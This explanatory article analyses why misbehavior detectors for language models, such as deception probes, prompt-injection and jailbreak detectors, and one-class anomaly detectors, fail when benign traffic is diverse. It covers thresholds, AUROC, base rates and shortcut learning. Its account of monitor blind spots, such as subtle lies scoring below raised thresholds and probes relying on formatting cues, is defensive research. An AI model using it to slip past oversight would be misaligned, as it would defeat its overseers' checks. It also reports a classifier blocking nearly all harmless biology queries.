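# Why misbehavior detectors trained on narrow benign data fail when normal behavior is diverse

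## What a misbehavior detector is and what it learns from benign data

A misbehavior detector is a program that monitors a language model and flags when it seems to be deceiving someone, helping with an attack or obeying instructions planted by an outsider. Developers fit most detectors to examples, some of which must be harmless so that the detector learns what not to flag. These harmless examples usually cover a much narrower range than everyday use of language models. *Benign reference data* means the harmless examples that developers use to train a detector or to set the score at which it raises a flag.

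In *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, Levy (2024) built a lie detector for the small open model Mistral-7B. Levy used pairs of prompts to make the model state facts honestly or dishonestly, and found a pattern in its activations that distinguished the two. The pattern also worked on new requests for facts and lies. But when Levy asked the model for fiction, including a science-fiction short story about a robot that feels emotions for the first time, the detector scored the fiction as far more dishonest than factual writing such as a history of the Silk Road, even though the fiction involved no deception. The training data contained facts and lies but no stories, so the detector had no examples from which to learn how to score fiction.

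### What a detector reads and how it scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the *activation*, which carries information about the text so far. In a model with eight billion parameters, this vector often has 4,096 entries. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Because the model already computes the activations, running a probe adds very little computation.

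The commonest probe is linear. For an activation x it computes

score = w·x + b,

where w is a vector of learned weights, w·x multiplies each entry of x by its weight and adds up the products, and b is a constant. Fitting usually means logistic regression: the function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of misbehavior, and the fitting procedure adjusts w and b until the training labels come out as probable as possible. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The fitting procedure chooses w only from differences among the training examples. A short story has some value of w·x too, but if no story was in the training data, that value is more or less an accident.

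The detector scores each token in a conversation, then has to combine those scores into one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), which studies how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, defines the standard linear probe as the mean of w·x over all n tokens. This works poorly when the bad part is short. Suppose 20 tokens in a document of 1,000 score +5 and the rest score −1. The mean is −0.88, which looks harmless. Taking the maximum gives +5 and catches the passage, but every additional harmless token is another chance for a stray high score, so long benign documents are more likely to raise false alarms. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compares several compromises, including the highest average over a sliding window and an "attention" probe, which learns how much weight to give each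 token.

A *two-class detector* learns from both benign and misbehaving examples. For deception, researchers often create the two classes as contrasting pairs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) follows a method from Apollo Research's deception probe, introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers present the same factual statement as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They drop the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot rely on whether the finished sentence is true, then train a logistic regression to predict which instruction came before. The benign examples in such a dataset are short factual statements made under an honesty instruction.

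A *one-class detector* sees benign examples only and flags whatever looks unlike them. Its attraction is that nobody has to collect examples of misbehavior in advance. A classical version computes the mean μ of the benign activations and their covariance Σ, a matrix that records how they spread and vary together, and scores a new activation by its Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

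which is the distance from the mean in units of the benign data's own spread. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, needs even less. That method finds the direction along which the activations of 200 harmless prompts vary most, measures the angle between each activation and that direction, and fits a bell curve to the 200 angles. A new prompt scores high if its angle would be improbable under the curve.

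Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) allow for more than one kind of normal behavior in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They first pass activations through a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of many (roughly 100 out of 16,384 for some models). One of their detectors sorts the benign examples into 50 to 200 clusters and scores a new input by its distance from the center of the nearest cluster, counting only the features that fire most often in benign data.

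The remaining common design is a second language model that acts as judge. Kramár and colleagues append the text to a fixed detection prompt and read the verdict from the judge's reply. McKenzie and colleagues, who aim to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, give the judge two possible continuations, one calling the text high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and convert their relative likelihoods into a score. A judge needs no training on benign reference data, because what it treats as normal depends on its general training and the wording of the prompt. It uses far more compute per conversation than a probe, so developers often screen every conversation with a probe and send only some to the judge.

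### Thresholds and error rates

Most of these detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the detector raises a flag. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 1,000 benign and 100 misbehaving conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Misbehaving | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the detector flags, here 20/1,000 or 2%. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of misbehaving cases that it flags, here 80/100 or 80%. Raising the threshold can lower either rate but cannot increase it. In this table, one case in eleven is misbehavior and one flag in five is false. Misbehavior is much rarer in real traffic, so with the same 2% FPR, most flags could easily be false.

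Developers commonly set the threshold from benign data alone. For a target false positive rate of 1%, they score a benign sample and set the threshold so that only the top 1% of scores exceed it. With 1,000 distinct scores, the threshold is the eleventh highest. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) includes thresholds of this kind, one set on normal traffic from the applications in the training data and another on normal traffic from the application under test. Benign data therefore affects both the detector's fit and its threshold, and the 1% rate holds only for traffic that resembles the benign sample.

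*AUROC* measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random misbehaving case scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two misbehaving cases score 3 and 1 and three benign cases score 2, 0 and −1, the misbehaving case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If 5% of benign cases score above every misbehaving case and the other 95% score below every one, the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of benign cases is above all the misbehaving cases, so the TPR there is zero. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception in language models that use tools, notes of its own probes that good ranking does not ensure good detection when few false alarms are allowed. AUROC also depends on the benign set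 as much as on the detector, so replacing arithmetic problems with short stories can change it even if the detector stays the same.

### Where benign reference data comes from

Much of the benign data comes from instruction sets, which are collections of requests with suitable answers. Detector researchers often use one called Alpaca. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from 175 instruction-and-answer pairs written by people and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They wanted cheap training data for a chat model and never mentioned using the set for detectors. They note that the answers are short because text-davinci-003 wrote short answers. Llorente-Saguer's 200 harmless prompts all come from a cleaned copy of Alpaca, so that detector's only examples of normal behavior are a small sample of one model's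 output. Natarajan and colleagues use Alpaca as the control set for adjusting their probes' scores.

Benchmarks are the other common source of benign data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) counts false alarms on Alpaca and six test sets, which include school mathematics, code and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Chen and colleagues use a safe pool of about 206,000 examples per model, which mixes Alpaca, mathematics, code and quiz questions with the harmless portions of datasets about harmful content. Even a large dataset of tidy questions and answers can lack variety, since it leaves out messier exchanges such as an argument over an invoice.

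*Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect probes, uses a broader pool of benign data. Its thirteen purely benign sources include the Enron email archive, customer-support chats, creative writing, Python exercises and records of tool use, alongside Alpaca and similar sets. But none of them is described as long documents, security work or text in languages other than English.

Benign reference data usually lacks fiction, roleplay, long documents, email, security work and other languages, and it also lacks code when it consists of factual statements. Some of these gaps have practical causes. Kramár and colleagues leave long inputs out of their main training data because storing and loading the activations of a prompt with up to a million tokens takes a lot of resources. Natarajan and colleagues ran all their experiments in English. Quality control can also narrow the sample.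 McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write training conversations in varied tones, lengths and languages and rate how much was at stake in each from 1 to 10. They then discarded everything between 4 and 7, which makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline conversations on which a detector is most likely to err.

The right label for roleplay is not obvious. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes two readings. One is that a model knowingly playing a part always produces falsehood, even when its character tells the truth. The other is that fictional text is not false at all. A developer has to choose a reading before counting a flag on a roleplay as a false alarm. Treating requested fiction as benign seems clearly better for a tool meant to catch models that mislead their users, and the rest of the argument assumes this choice.

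### Far benign data and hard negatives

Benign data can be difficult for a detector because it is very different from the reference data or because it resembles misbehavior. *Far benign data* differs from the reference data in topic or format, such as a Python file for a detector that has seen only encyclopedia facts, or a 300-page contract for one that has seen only short questions. A *hard negative* is a benign example that closely resembles misbehavior. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw, which is a history question that uses an attacker's vocabulary. XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with aggressive wording, provides hard negatives for detectors of harmful requests.

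Developers may care much more about false alarms on one kind of benign data than on another. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight false alarms on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as those on security-related hard negatives, because the detector should almost never flag ordinary users, while an occasional mistake on a question about hacking is tolerable. A low false positive rate on one kind of benign data is therefore poor evidence about the rate on the other.

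Whether an example is "far" depends on the reference set, and whether it is a "hard negative" depends on what the detector is meant to catch. Fiction is far from a reference set of factual statements. It is also a hard negative for a lie detector, because Levy is surely right that inventing a story has something in common with inventing a lie. For a detector of cyberattack requests, fiction would usually be far but not a hard negative.

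### Three effects of more varied benign data

Statements such as "the detector fails on diverse data" conflate three effects with different causes, and fixing one may not help with another.

**A fixed detector is used on new kinds of benign data.** The traffic changes, but nobody retrains the detector. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it later scores. A one-class detector will, almost by definition, raise false alarms, since it scores unfamiliarity and the new data are unfamiliar. A two-class probe is less predictable because the new activations may fall on either side of the threshold, depending on where they lie along w. The TPR on the old misbehaving cases stays the same as long as the threshold does, because their scores have not changed. It falls if an operator gets tired of the alarms and raises the threshold,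 a danger that Chen and colleagues point out for their own method.

**A detector refitted on broader benign data accepts more behavior as normal, so it may miss more misbehavior.** For example, a one-class detector might reduce each activation to a single number and flag anything more than three standard deviations from the benign mean. If the benign numbers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it flags misbehavior at 4. Suppose the developer then adds code, fiction and email to the benign data, and the standard deviation grows to 2. The cut-off moves to 6, so the detector stops raising false alarms on stories but also misses the misbehavior at 4. How much a real detector loses depends on its form. One that keeps separate clusters can admit fiction without admitting everything between fiction and arithmetic, and a two-class probe may find a new direction w that classifies stories correctly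 and still separates lies. But neither can catch misbehavior that lies right among the new benign examples.

Refitting also differs from *calibration*, which uses a small labeled sample to adjust scores or thresholds without changing the detector itself. Calibration can be as simple as moving the threshold. Chen and colleagues rescale the scores separately in each cluster, which can change the order of cases from different clusters and therefore the AUROC. Applying one order-preserving rescaling to all scores would not change the AUROC.

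A detector trained on both benign and misbehaving examples can learn a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Kale and Vishwanath describe an example in probes for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or file that a model will read. In the usual training data, the misbehaving examples are moments just after the model has read planted text, and the benign examples are other moments from the same attacked sessions. The two groups differ in the planted instructions, in how far along the conversation is, and in how much text the model has just read. A probe can therefore separate them by position and length while hardly using the planted instructions.

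An ordinary held-out test will not expose this shortcut, because the test examples come from the same process and carry the same cue. A *leave-one-dataset-out test*, which trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out, is more likely to expose it, provided the left-out dataset lacks the cue. Kale and Vishwanath make closer comparisons by pairing each attack with a "clean twin" (the same moment in the same task without the planted text) and a look-alike (a harmless notice in the attack's formatting). They also test the probe on harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. More benign data removes the shortcut only if some of it carries the cue. A probe that relies on the attack's formatting would still rely on it after training on a million more harmless emails if none of them had that formatting.

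The same false alarm can fit more than one of these descriptions. Levy's detector was not trained on fiction, so it may have flagged a story simply because the data was unfamiliar. It may also have learned the shortcut of classifying anything other than factual recall as lying, which is close to Levy's own suggestion. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test that holds the genre fixed and varies the honesty, for example by comparing a story that a user asked for with an equally inventive account that the model presents as true.

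## How one threshold behaves when benign traffic is a mixture

How much Levy's false alarms on fiction would matter in practice depends on how much fiction people ask for. If benign traffic consists of several groups, such as factual questions, code and stories, a detector with threshold t has an overall false positive rate of

FPR(t) = p₁·FPR₁(t) + p₂·FPR₂(t) + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of benign traffic, which add up to 1, and FPR₁(t) is the share of group 1 that scores above t.

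Suppose a developer has benign data only from group 1 and sets t so that FPR₁ is 1%. The FPRs of the other groups are still unknown. If group 1 makes up 90% of benign traffic, the overall FPR could be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the other groups' benign traffic scores above t, to 10.9%, if all of it does.

A representative sample of all benign traffic would let the developer control the overall FPR, but the rate for a single group could still be high. If a group makes up 1% of benign traffic, a detector that flags all of that group's conversations and no others has an overall FPR of 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a mild case from AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes tool-using language models to planted instructions. One monitor raised false alarms in 2.67% of cases overall but in 14.29% of those set in the workplace chat program Slack. There were only two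 false alarms, both in Slack, so the 14.29% is a rough figure.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) used larger samples in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They tested a logistic regression that looks for signs of hijacking in the record of a model's tool calls. At a threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data, it flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. Hard negatives made up 27% of the benign test sessions, so the overall false positive rate was 0.73 × 11.8% + 0.27 × 38.7%, or about 19%. The same detector's rate could have been anywhere from about 12% to 39%, depending on the proportion of hard negatives.

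### A worked example

The effect of a mixture is easy to calculate if scores are normally distributed. Suppose familiar benign scores have a mean of 0, misbehaving scores have a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If the developer sets the threshold at 2.33, about 1% of the familiar benign cases and 95% of the misbehaving cases score above it.

Then 10% of benign cases start coming from a new group whose scores follow N(1.5, 1). The threshold is only 0.83 standard deviations above this group's mean, so the detector flags about 20% of the group. The overall FPR rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.9%, while the TPR stays at 95%. The new group produces about 70% of the false alarms.

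The developer can raise the threshold until the overall FPR is back at 1%, or further, until no group has a rate above 1%:

| Threshold | FPR, familiar group | FPR, new group | FPR, overall | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 20% | 2.9% | 95% |
| 2.89 | 0.2% | 8% | 1.0% | 87% |
| 3.83 | 0.006% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 57% |

Detection falls in the last row because a single threshold has to be strict enough to limit false alarms in the worst group, which pushes the false-alarm rate for the familiar 90% of traffic far below the target. Separate thresholds for each group might avoid some of this loss if the developer can tell the groups apart.

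Holding every group to an FPR limit also requires benign data from every group. Gao uses the standard result that a developer needs at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α) independent benign cases to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the FPR below a limit α. That is 59 cases for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit, and at these minimum sample sizes the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample. At the 1% limit, ten groups would need about 3,000 cases in total, and the guarantee would not cover a group that nobody had thought of.

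Real detectors can do worse than the example. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. They set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and ran the detectors on benign prompts from real chatbot users. A detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful prompts, flagged 12% to 27% of one real-user collection, depending on the language model. On a second collection, the FPR was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of five detectors and four models. Sampling error in a threshold based on 200 prompts could explain rates up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher.

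When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds on real-user prompts, false alarms fell to roughly the intended rate, but detection fell too. A linear probe on the model Llama-2 had caught 95% of attacks, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak, and caught 71% after the reset. On another model, Vicuna, the same kind of probe dropped from 77% to 40%. The probes had not changed, so the earlier detection rates depended on thresholds that were too low for real users.

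### Why AUROC barely changes

In the worked example, adding the new group lowers AUROC only from about 0.998 to 0.994. Like the FPR, AUROC is an average weighted by the groups' shares, here 0.998 for the familiar 90% and 0.961 for the new 10%. Even the new group's AUROC looks respectable, although the detector flags a fifth of that group.

An AUROC of 0.994 means that if a developer set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen misbehaving case, the FPR would average 0.6%. It is this low because most misbehaving scores are near 4, and few benign cases score that high, even in the new group. But to catch 95% of misbehavior, the threshold has to drop to about 2.33, and a considerable share of the new group scores above that.

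AUROC can also stay exactly the same while the FPR jumps, because it measures only how well the scores separate benign cases from misbehaving ones. Adding 1.5 to every score in the original example, benign and misbehaving alike, keeps every pair in order but makes the detector flag 20% of benign cases. Raising the threshold by 1.5 restores both error rates. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns object detection with laser scanners, distinguishes such shifted scores from weaker separation, where no threshold can recover the old performance. The new group in the worked example weakens separation, so every repair in the table lowers the detection rate.

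Good ranking within each group does not guarantee that one threshold will work for all of them. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) makes this point about matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose each topic has a different baseline score, so that the harmless requests in three pairs score 1, 3 and 5, and their harmful counterparts score 2, 4 and 6. The harmful request scores higher in every pair, but a threshold low enough to catch all three harmful requests also flags two of the harmless ones.

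The gap between ranking and detection can be much larger with real scores than with bell curves. One family of jailbreaks in Tehabsim and colleagues' tests attaches an optimized string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for this family. Two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC would give a TPR of about 72% at a 5% FPR, but MTK caught 11% of these attacks. When the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, it caught all of them. The attacks evidently had very similar scores, just under the threshold.

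When a model works in many steps, each check is another chance for a false alarm. In Gao's results, a probe ranked individual attempts at a task with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. This is partly because each case contained up to ten attempts, and Gao counted a false alarm on any safe attempt against the whole case, which requires a stricter threshold. If a detector has a 5% FPR on each check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Long benign sessions therefore form their own high-FPR group, even if nothing in them looks unusual.

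### Base rates

An FPR of 2.9% may sound tolerable. Whether it is depends on how rare misbehavior is, an argument that computer security researchers know from intrusion detection. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to the alarms of systems that monitor computer networks. If a share r of all cases is misbehavior, the share of flags that are correct, called the *precision*, is

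precision = r·TPR / (r·TPR + (1 − r)·FPR).

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves misbehavior. In a million conversations, the detector in the worked example catches 95 of the 100 that do. Before the new group arrives, it also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so 0.9% of its flags are correct. Afterwards, it raises about 29,000 false alarms, and the share of correct flags falls to 0.3%. Moving the threshold to 3.83 raises that share to about 5%, but the detector then misses 43 of the 100 misbehaving conversations.

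Axelsson's own example was a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of them are real. Axelsson concluded that what such a system can do depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognizes intrusions. This is because improving the TPR from 70% to 100% can multiply precision by at most 1.43, while cutting the FPR to a hundredth can multiply it by almost 100 when misbehavior is rare.

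Most tests of language-model detectors contain far more misbehavior than the worked example. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or faulty agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. If 2% of sessions were attacks, their own logistic regression, which had an AUROC of 0.879, would have a precision of 11.7% with only ordinary benign sessions, 7.6% with the test set's mixture and 3.9% with only hard negatives. So even with the same detector, threshold and attack rate, the choice of benign data changes precision threefold. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misbehavior, adjusts for base rates but uses an assumed misbehavior rate of 8%. At that rate, the detector in the worked example would have a precision of 89% before the new group arrives and 74% after. Both figures look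 fine, but they don't show how precise the detector would be on traffic where misbehavior is 800 times rarer.

The base rate of deception in deployed models is uncertain, and 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. Still, the true rate would have to be about 300 times higher for half of the flags in the 2.9% case to be correct.

Axelsson also suspected that narrow benign data had made the detectors of the time look better than they were. In tests for DARPA, a US defense research agency, detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack, but false alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson guessed that the testers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the harmless background traffic, which would favor detectors with an overly specific model of normal use. Axelsson could not check this because of export restrictions on the test data.

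### Which misbehavior a higher threshold misses

Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 2.89 makes the detector miss the misbehaving cases that score between those two numbers. These cases are a biased sample of misbehavior, because low-scoring cases are likely to include brief lapses in long conversations, attacks unlike those in the training data, and lies that closely resemble honest answers.

Suppose misbehavior comes in a blatant form with scores following N(5, 1) and a subtle form with scores following N(3, 1). At a threshold of 2.33, the detector catches more than 99% of the blatant cases and 75% of the subtle ones. At 2.89, it catches 98% and 54%. At 3.83, it catches 88% and only 20%. An average TPR would hide most of the drop in detection of subtle cases, especially if the test set consists mainly of blatant cases, which are easier to collect.

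*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that, at a false positive rate of 2%, a safety classifier alone caught 44% of misaligned cases on average, and the same classifier combined with Mahalanobis distance caught 56%. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, they caught 34% and 35%. The extra cases that the distance measure helped catch at 2% apparently had low scores, and the stricter threshold missed nearly all of them.

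### What a false alarm costs

If each flagged conversation goes to a human reviewer, false alarms take up review time, and when that time is limited, reviewers miss some of the misbehavior that the detector caught. At five minutes each, the 29,000 flags per million conversations in the worked example would take about 2,400 hours. If the reviewers can read only 10,000 and pick them at random, they will see about 32 of the 95 misbehaving cases that the detector caught. If they start with the highest scores, they will see about 87, the same number as if the threshold were raised to 2.89.

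Reviewers may also stop taking the alarms seriously. Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggests that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. In the worked example, more than 99% of the warnings are false. The research did not cover security staff or people who review chatbot logs, so we can only guess when they would lose faith.

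If a flag blocks the request, the overall FPR is a poor measure of how much false positives harm users. Assuming errors are independent, someone who makes ten requests a day, all from the new group, has about a 90% chance of at least one wrongful block each day, compared with about 10% for someone whose ten requests all come from the familiar group.

When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5, it accepted an FPR close to 100% for one group in the benign mixture, people with biology queries, so that everyone else could use the model. A classifier blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected many false positives but considered them worthwhile because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)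 describes reports from some users that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

Anthropic later retrained the classifier on data that described harmless uses of biology in more detail, and rerouted biology requests fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no TPR for either version, so the effect on missed cases is unclear.

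The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 2.89 to 2.33 catches about nine more of the 100 misbehaving cases per million conversations and adds about 19,000 false alarms, or more than 2,000 for each additional catch. That could be worthwhile if a miss might help someone build a biological weapon and a false alarm means a weaker answer to a homework question. It almost certainly isn't worthwhile for a detector that looks for small lies about whether a model has finished a task.

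## What theory says about learning from normal data alone

Moving a threshold trades false alarms for misses. To reduce both, a one-class detector needs a better description of benign behavior. Assuming a perfect description is one way to find out how much a better one could help.

### The best rule when the benign density is known

Knowing the density p(x) of benign activations, which is high where benign cases lie close together and low where they are sparse, doesn't settle which cases to flag. Infinitely many regions contain 95% of the benign cases (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*). For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one such region runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and another is everything except the interval from −0.063 to 0.063. Flagging the cases outside either region gives an FPR of 5%.

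To choose between them, the developer has to make an assumption about the anomalies, usually that they are spread uniformly, say from −10 to 10. The first region then misses about 20% of anomalies and the second more than 99%. Under this assumption, the best rule accepts x when p(x) > λ and flags it otherwise, with λ set to give the desired FPR. The accepted region is a *level set* of the density, and it has the smallest volume of any region containing the same share of benign cases.

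*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to anomaly detection. Suppose normal data has density p(x) and anomalies have density q(x). To catch the most anomalies at a given false positive rate, a detector should flag the cases with the lowest ratio p(x)/q(x). If q is uniform, this ratio is proportional to p(x), so flagging the cases with the lowest p(x) is optimal when misbehavior is uniformly distributed, but not in general.

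### Fitting a boundary

Estimating a density in thousands of dimensions takes a great deal of data, and two older methods skip that step and fit a boundary directly. The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 1999, maps each of n benign examples xᵢ to a vector of features φ(xᵢ) and minimizes

½‖w‖² + (1/(νn))·Σξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

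It fits a plane that separates most of the benign examples from the origin by as wide a gap as possible, then flags a new case x if w·φ(x) < ρ. Each ξᵢ measures how far a training example falls on the wrong side of the plane, and ν caps the share of training examples that may fall there.

Tax and Duin's support vector data description (2004) fits a small ball around the examples instead. It minimizes

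R² + C·Σξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where c is the ball's center, R is its radius and C is the penalty for leaving examples outside. Both methods estimate roughly where benign data occurs, not how common each part of it is. According to Zhang and colleagues, that is enough if all the relevant anomalies lie outside the benign region.

The shape of the boundary depends on φ. If φ(x) = x, the second method draws an ordinary ball, while the first accepts everything beyond its plane, however distant. With a Gaussian kernel, which compares examples by how close they are, both can draw separate boundaries around separate clusters.

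### Open space

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) studies the problem of accepting everything beyond a plane. *Open-set recognition* is classification in which new classes can appear after training. In the paper's example, a classifier learns to tell dogs from birds and frogs. A linear classifier divides the whole space in two, so a raccoon may land in the "dog" half because no training example limits how far that half extends.

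Scheirer and colleagues use *open space* for the region far from the known data. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts x as a dog and 0 elsewhere. The *open space risk* is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where O is the accepted open space and S is a large ball containing both O and the dog examples. If the classifier accepts 10 units of volume and 6 of them are far from any dog in the training data, the risk is 0.6. Scheirer and colleagues propose minimizing this risk plus a weighted measure of training error. Their own classifier adds a second plane, so that it accepts a slab and not half of the space. The formula leaves open how far from the data "open" begins, which the developer has to decide.

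A linear misbehavior probe also assigns a label to all of open space, which may be why Levy's detector flagged fiction. A one-class detector with a closed boundary flags all of open space, so it catches unfamiliar misbehavior but also raises false alarms on unfamiliar benign behavior. These false alarms are rare when the normal class is dogs, which look fairly alike, but more common when it is the benign uses of a language model, which vary more.

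### Two costs of diversity

Suppose benign behavior comes in k kinds that lie far apart, and accepting 95% of each kind takes a volume V. The detector must then accept a volume of kV. If misbehavior is uniform over a region of volume W that contains all the kinds, the detector misses kV/W of it. If V is 1% of W, the detector misses 1% of misbehavior when there is one benign kind and 20% when there are twenty.

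How much misbehavior a detector misses by accepting a new kind of benign behavior depends on how much misbehavior resembles that kind, and benign data alone can't reveal that. If misbehavior were spread uniformly, the detector would miss almost none of it in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a ball with half the radius of another has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its volume, so even a million benign kinds of that size would fill almost none of the space. But real misbehavior is not uniform, since a lie about an invoice looks a lot like a true statement about one.

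The other problem arises when the detector assumes a distribution whose shape doesn't fit the data. Suppose benign scores form two equally large clusters, centered at −4 and +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single bell curve fitted to both has mean 0 and standard deviation √17, or about 4.1. The curve peaks at 0, so the detector treats a score of 0 as the most normal, even though almost no benign scores fall near it.

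The table supposes that misbehavior follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Each detector has an FPR of 5% on the benign data used to fit it:

| Benign data | Detector | Accepted range | Misbehavior missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster at −4 only | One bell curve | −5.96 to −2.04 | 2% |
| Both clusters | One bell curve | −5.64 to 5.64 | nearly 100% |
| Both clusters | Mixture of two bell curves | −5.96 to −2.04 and 2.04 to 5.96 | 4% |

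With one bell curve, adding the second cluster lowers the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.005, so the detector ranks nearly every misbehaving case as more normal than a benign one. The mixture brings the AUROC back to about 0.99. The mixture's density at 0 is roughly 1,500 times lower than at the center of a cluster. Misses still rise from 2% to 4% because the mixture accepts twice the volume.

A detector based on Mahalanobis distance uses one mean and one covariance matrix, so it can fail in the same way along any direction in which kinds of benign behavior differ. Clustering helps, but it requires enough examples in each cluster. Chen and colleagues prove that sparse features can keep the number required manageable.

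Diversity can also help such a detector. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for topic and one for honesty, and benign examples have a standard deviation of 1 in each. If distance is measured in standard deviations, an honest essay 5 units from the benign mean on topic has a distance of 5, and a lie 4 units away on honesty has a distance of 4, so the detector rates the essay as more anomalous than the lie. If the developer adds essays on many topics until the standard deviation for topic is 5, the honest essay's distance falls to 1 while the lie's stays at 4. The broader benign data makes the detector less sensitive to topic. Diversity hurts detection when benign examples vary in the same direction as misbehavior.

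### When a benign sample is enough

Developers have a sample of benign data but don't know its density. Most of the theory on what such a sample can achieve comes from research on *out-of-distribution (OOD) detection*, which means recognizing inputs from a different source than the training data. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines a *domain* as a benign distribution and an anomaly distribution, mixed in some proportion. A learning method receives n examples from the benign distribution and picks a detector from a fixed class H, such as all linear rules. Detection is *learnable* over a set of domains if some method's expected error approaches that of the best detector in H as n grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the set. The guarantee has to cover every proportion because the benign examples contain no information about how common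 anomalies will be.

They show that detection is not learnable under mild conditions. This holds if at least one domain in the set has overlapping benign and anomaly distributions, some detectors in H can bring false alarms arbitrarily close to zero, and some, possibly different ones, can do the same for misses. A class that includes "accept everything" and "flag everything" meets both conditions on the detectors.

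Suppose a region contains 10% of benign cases and 50% of misbehaving ones. If misbehavior makes up half of all cases, flagging the region correctly flags 25% of all cases and wrongly flags 5%, so the best detector flags it. If misbehavior makes up 1%, flagging the region correctly flags 0.5% and wrongly flags 9.9%, so the best detector accepts it. The benign training data is the same in both situations, so it can't determine whether the region should be flagged.

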